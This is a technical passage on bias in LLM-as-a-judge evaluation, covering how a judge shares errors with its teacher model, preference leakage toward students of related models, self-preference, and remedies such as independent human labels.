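- Describe the search for overlap and give the number of matches on both sides, in training rows and in test items.
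- Give the accuracy on the full test and on the items without a match, with the number of items in each.
- Give the same two accuracies for the base model before judge training.
- Include at least one test whose questions are newer than the base model, or a private one.
- Say who or what produced the test labels, since labels from the judge's own teacher raise a separate problem.
- Publish hashes of the training questions, so that others can check for exact copies in future tests even if the data itself can't be released.

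## Tests and judged models that share the judge's teacher

A judge's results can mislead even if none of the test material was in its training data. Suppose a small judge was trained on GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 also labelled the test, the judge's score counts GPT-4's mistakes as correct answers when the judge repeats them. If GPT-4 wrote the training data for one of the generators being compared, the judge may favour that generator because its responses resemble GPT-4's. A search for matching text won't find either problem, because both can occur without it.

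### Shared errors in test labels

Suppose GPT-4 labels a test of 100 pairs and gets 10 of them wrong. Judge A, trained on other labels from GPT-4, is right on 80 of the 90 correctly labelled pairs and repeats GPT-4's mistake on 7 of the other 10. It scores 87% on the test, although only 83 of its verdicts are right. Judge B, trained on human labels, is right on 83 of the 90 and repeats 2 of the mistakes. It scores 85%, lower than Judge A, although 91 of its verdicts are right.

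With two possible labels, the error in a judge's score is

e(2s − 1),

where e is the share of wrong test labels and s is the share of those on which the judge repeats the mistake. This gives +4 points for judge A and −6 for judge B. The error can't exceed e in either direction, so it matters most when the leading judges are close together. JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4, its own teacher, is the extreme case, since GPT-4 supplied all the test labels.

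In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues argue that RewardBench favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 determined the correct response for some Chat-Hard pairs. The evidence comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model, trained on human labels, with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, whose training data includes some judgments by GPT-4. The table also gives the number of pairs in each subset, taken from *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench.

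| Chat-Hard subset | Pairs | Nvidia's model | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

Skywork leads by 26 pairs, 23 of them in the last three subsets, which Wang and colleagues say GPT-4 labelled. Those 23 pairs account for 5 points on Chat-Hard and about 1.3 points on RewardBench as a whole, where the two models' scores differ by only 0.3 points.

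"Labelled by GPT-4" is not quite right for the two LLMBar subsets, GPTInst and GPTOut. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) explain that for GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote a slightly different instruction and ChatGPT answered it, which produced the worse response. For GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote an attractive but unhelpful response directly. The researchers then checked every pair, and experts agreed on 94% of LLMBar's labels, so few of the labels in these subsets can be GPT-4's mistakes.

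A more likely explanation is that Skywork was trained on similar pairs, since its training data includes OffsetBias. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote the worse responses in at least part of that dataset, either from off-topic instructions or with deliberate errors. The advantage would still come from a shared origin, but through the way the pairs were made rather than through wrong labels.

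### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote a generator's training data. They call that model the data generator, and the generator trained on its output the student. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness between the judge and the data generator:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
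- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so share a design and much of their pre-training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used SFT to train a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They chose the base versions because the chat versions may already have learned from other models' outputs. The three large models then compared the trained models' answers on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

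Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to model i's student. The preference leakage score for models i and j is

PLS(i, j) = ½ [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ],

where AVG(i, j) = ½ [ WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ].

On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the GPT-4o student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student (18.3 here).

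These are the scores averaged over the two benchmarks, including a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Models that judged and wrote the data | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
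| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The bias can be large enough to reverse a ranking, but two of the six pairs of models show almost none. A shared source is therefore a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't establish how much there is. The score measures only the disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is biased. Li and colleagues had three people compare responses to 100 of the questions, and found that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. The score also depends on the prompt's wording. For GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard, rewording the prompt raised the score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

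### When the leakage is larger

Li and colleagues ran most of their further experiments with GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the most leakage, so the results are better evidence of what raises or lowers the bias than of its usual size.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Score, Mistral-7B students |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data generator trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
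| Data generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series (e.g. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

Passing the data through an intermediate model barely weakened the effect, so a generator can pick up a judge's preferences from a model that the generator's developer considers independent.

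The score varied widely with the training method, from 23.6% with SFT to 5.2% with DPO and −2.7% when the student only saw four examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues attribute the lower DPO score to the method, but the data differed as well. The large models wrote the responses for SFT, but for DPO they only chose between two. Copying a model's text may transmit more of its style than learning from its choices.

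Smaller students tended to produce more leakage. The leakage score fell from 31.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 25.6% for the 14-billion one, and from 26.8% for the 1-billion Llama 3 model to 23.4% for the 8-billion one. The trend isn't smooth, since the 3-billion model had the highest score among the Qwen2.5 students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as formatting.

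They also replaced part of the training data with human-written text or with responses from other models. Leakage rose with the share of text from the data generator, and no threshold separated safe mixtures from unsafe ones. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing.

### Why it is hard to detect

Li and colleagues tested whether judges recognise their own students' text, which could explain why they favour it. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to pick out their own student's response from two. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. However, a small BERT classifier identified which of the three students had written a response with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The students' responses therefore have distinctive features, but asking a judge to identify its student's response doesn't reveal the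 bias.

Style accounts for part of it. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't use it to trace the connection.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. It differs from preference leakage, which can occur even when the judge wrote none of the responses. Excluding the judge's own responses from a comparison removes self-preference but not preference leakage.

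Self-preference also varies a lot between judges. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges overrated their own answers on Arena-Hard by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more a judge favoured a generator than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six control judges. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points and GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's by 5.3, but GPT-4o-mini disfavoured an older GPT-4's by 7.0. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that judges did not uniformly prefer responses from their own model family.

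### Evidence from small tuned judges

*Preference Leakage* uses large prompted models as judges. A small judge trained on GPT-4's labels is related to GPT-4 under the paper's definition of inheritance, but the inheritance experiment tested only the reverse case, where the data generator had learned from the judge. A tuned judge learns its teacher's preferences by design, so there is good reason to expect some bias. It may also be related to two model families, through its base model and its teacher.

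Liu and colleagues provide the most direct test. They trained copies of Mistral-7B on different teachers' judgments of the same roughly 3,400 pairs. Their bias test uses OffsetBias pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse response and another model wrote the better one. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Source of training judgments | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 32.2 | 57.1 | 46.2 |
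| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 70.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 71.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4, corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4, corrected with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 71.6 | 60.8 |

The judge trained by GPT-4 did about as well as the others on ordinary human preferences, but did worst when it had to reject GPT-4's text. Much of this bias seems to come from the explanations. When Liu and colleagues kept only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same response, the GPT-4-trained judge still scored 18.0% on OffsetBias, compared with 23.0% for the GPT-3.5-trained judge. GPT-4's explanations often praised depth and extensive citations, which are common in its own responses, and the trained judge rewarded these features even in off-topic answers.

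Liu and colleagues conclude that biased labels also contribute, because the gap between the two judges shrank once the labels matched. The gap did shrink for one of their training sets, from 8.7 to 5.0 points, but it grew for the other, from 6.1 to 7.3.

OffsetBias is also an imperfect test of whether a judge prefers GPT-4's responses. Its worse responses are deliberate traps, so a judge with a low score may favor polished but wrong answers from any model. Testing the judge on similar traps written by a different model would have separated the two explanations.

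A teacher's explanations can help a judge as well as harm it. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), judges trained first on a teacher's reasoning were less biased after GRPO than one trained first on labels alone. The choice of teacher still affected the result.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test that found no bias of this kind. Two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on dental hygiene coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5, and five prompted judges scored their output. None of the judges met the criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. But the test for favouring the data source relied on the bias growing with the amount of training data, so it could have missed a bias already present with the smallest training set. The study also had no expert labels.

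None of these studies tested a small tuned judge that compares generators trained by the judge's own teacher. Liu and colleagues tested the teacher's own text, and DeShong and colleagues used prompted judges.

### Remedies

A judge gets no credit for repeating its teacher's mistakes if humans label the test data, and training it on human labels leaves it with no teacher to imitate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking any judge with a single teacher against independent human labels. Wang and colleagues used human labels for HelpSteer3-Preference and also replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations with text from the 17 models they name. Answer keys and program tests also avoid relying on the teacher, but they don't work for open-ended writing, where leakage is more pronounced.

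Using several teachers helps only if they differ in the right ways. A judge trained on a mix of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judgments scored 19.4% on OffsetBias, hardly better than with GPT-4 alone, while mixing GPT-4 with Qwen2.5-7B gave 33.5%. The corrected judges in the table use a more elaborate method. Liu and colleagues train a model on pairs where both teachers agree, use it to drop pairs without a clear winner, and have the second teacher rewrite GPT-4's explanations to focus on serious flaws. This more than doubled the score to 39.1%, which is still below chance. Explanations about serious flaws may also teach the judge to spot traps in general, whichever teacher wrote the explanations.

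Agreement among several judges does not replace independent labels. Models may agree because they reason independently, saw the same test material or inherited the same habits (*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, 2026).

Telling the judge to be impartial doesn't seem to reduce its bias toward its students. On human-labelled pairs that included a response from one of GPT-4's students, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 without a remedy and 18.3 with a warning in the prompt. Estimating the bias on similar held-out pairs and correcting for it reduced the difference to 7.3.

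To make these checks possible, a report should name the sources of the judge's training data and of the test labels, who wrote the test responses, and what data each generator was trained on. Naming only the immediate source isn't enough, because much of the bias remained after passing through an intermediate model.

If the origin of a generator's data is unknown, a developer can measure the bias by applying Mikhailov and colleagues' method to suspected students. People label a sample of pairs from the two generators, and the developer compares the win rates from these labels with those from the judge and from judges with unrelated teachers. With 400 pairs, the human win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a bias of 18 points but not one of 3.
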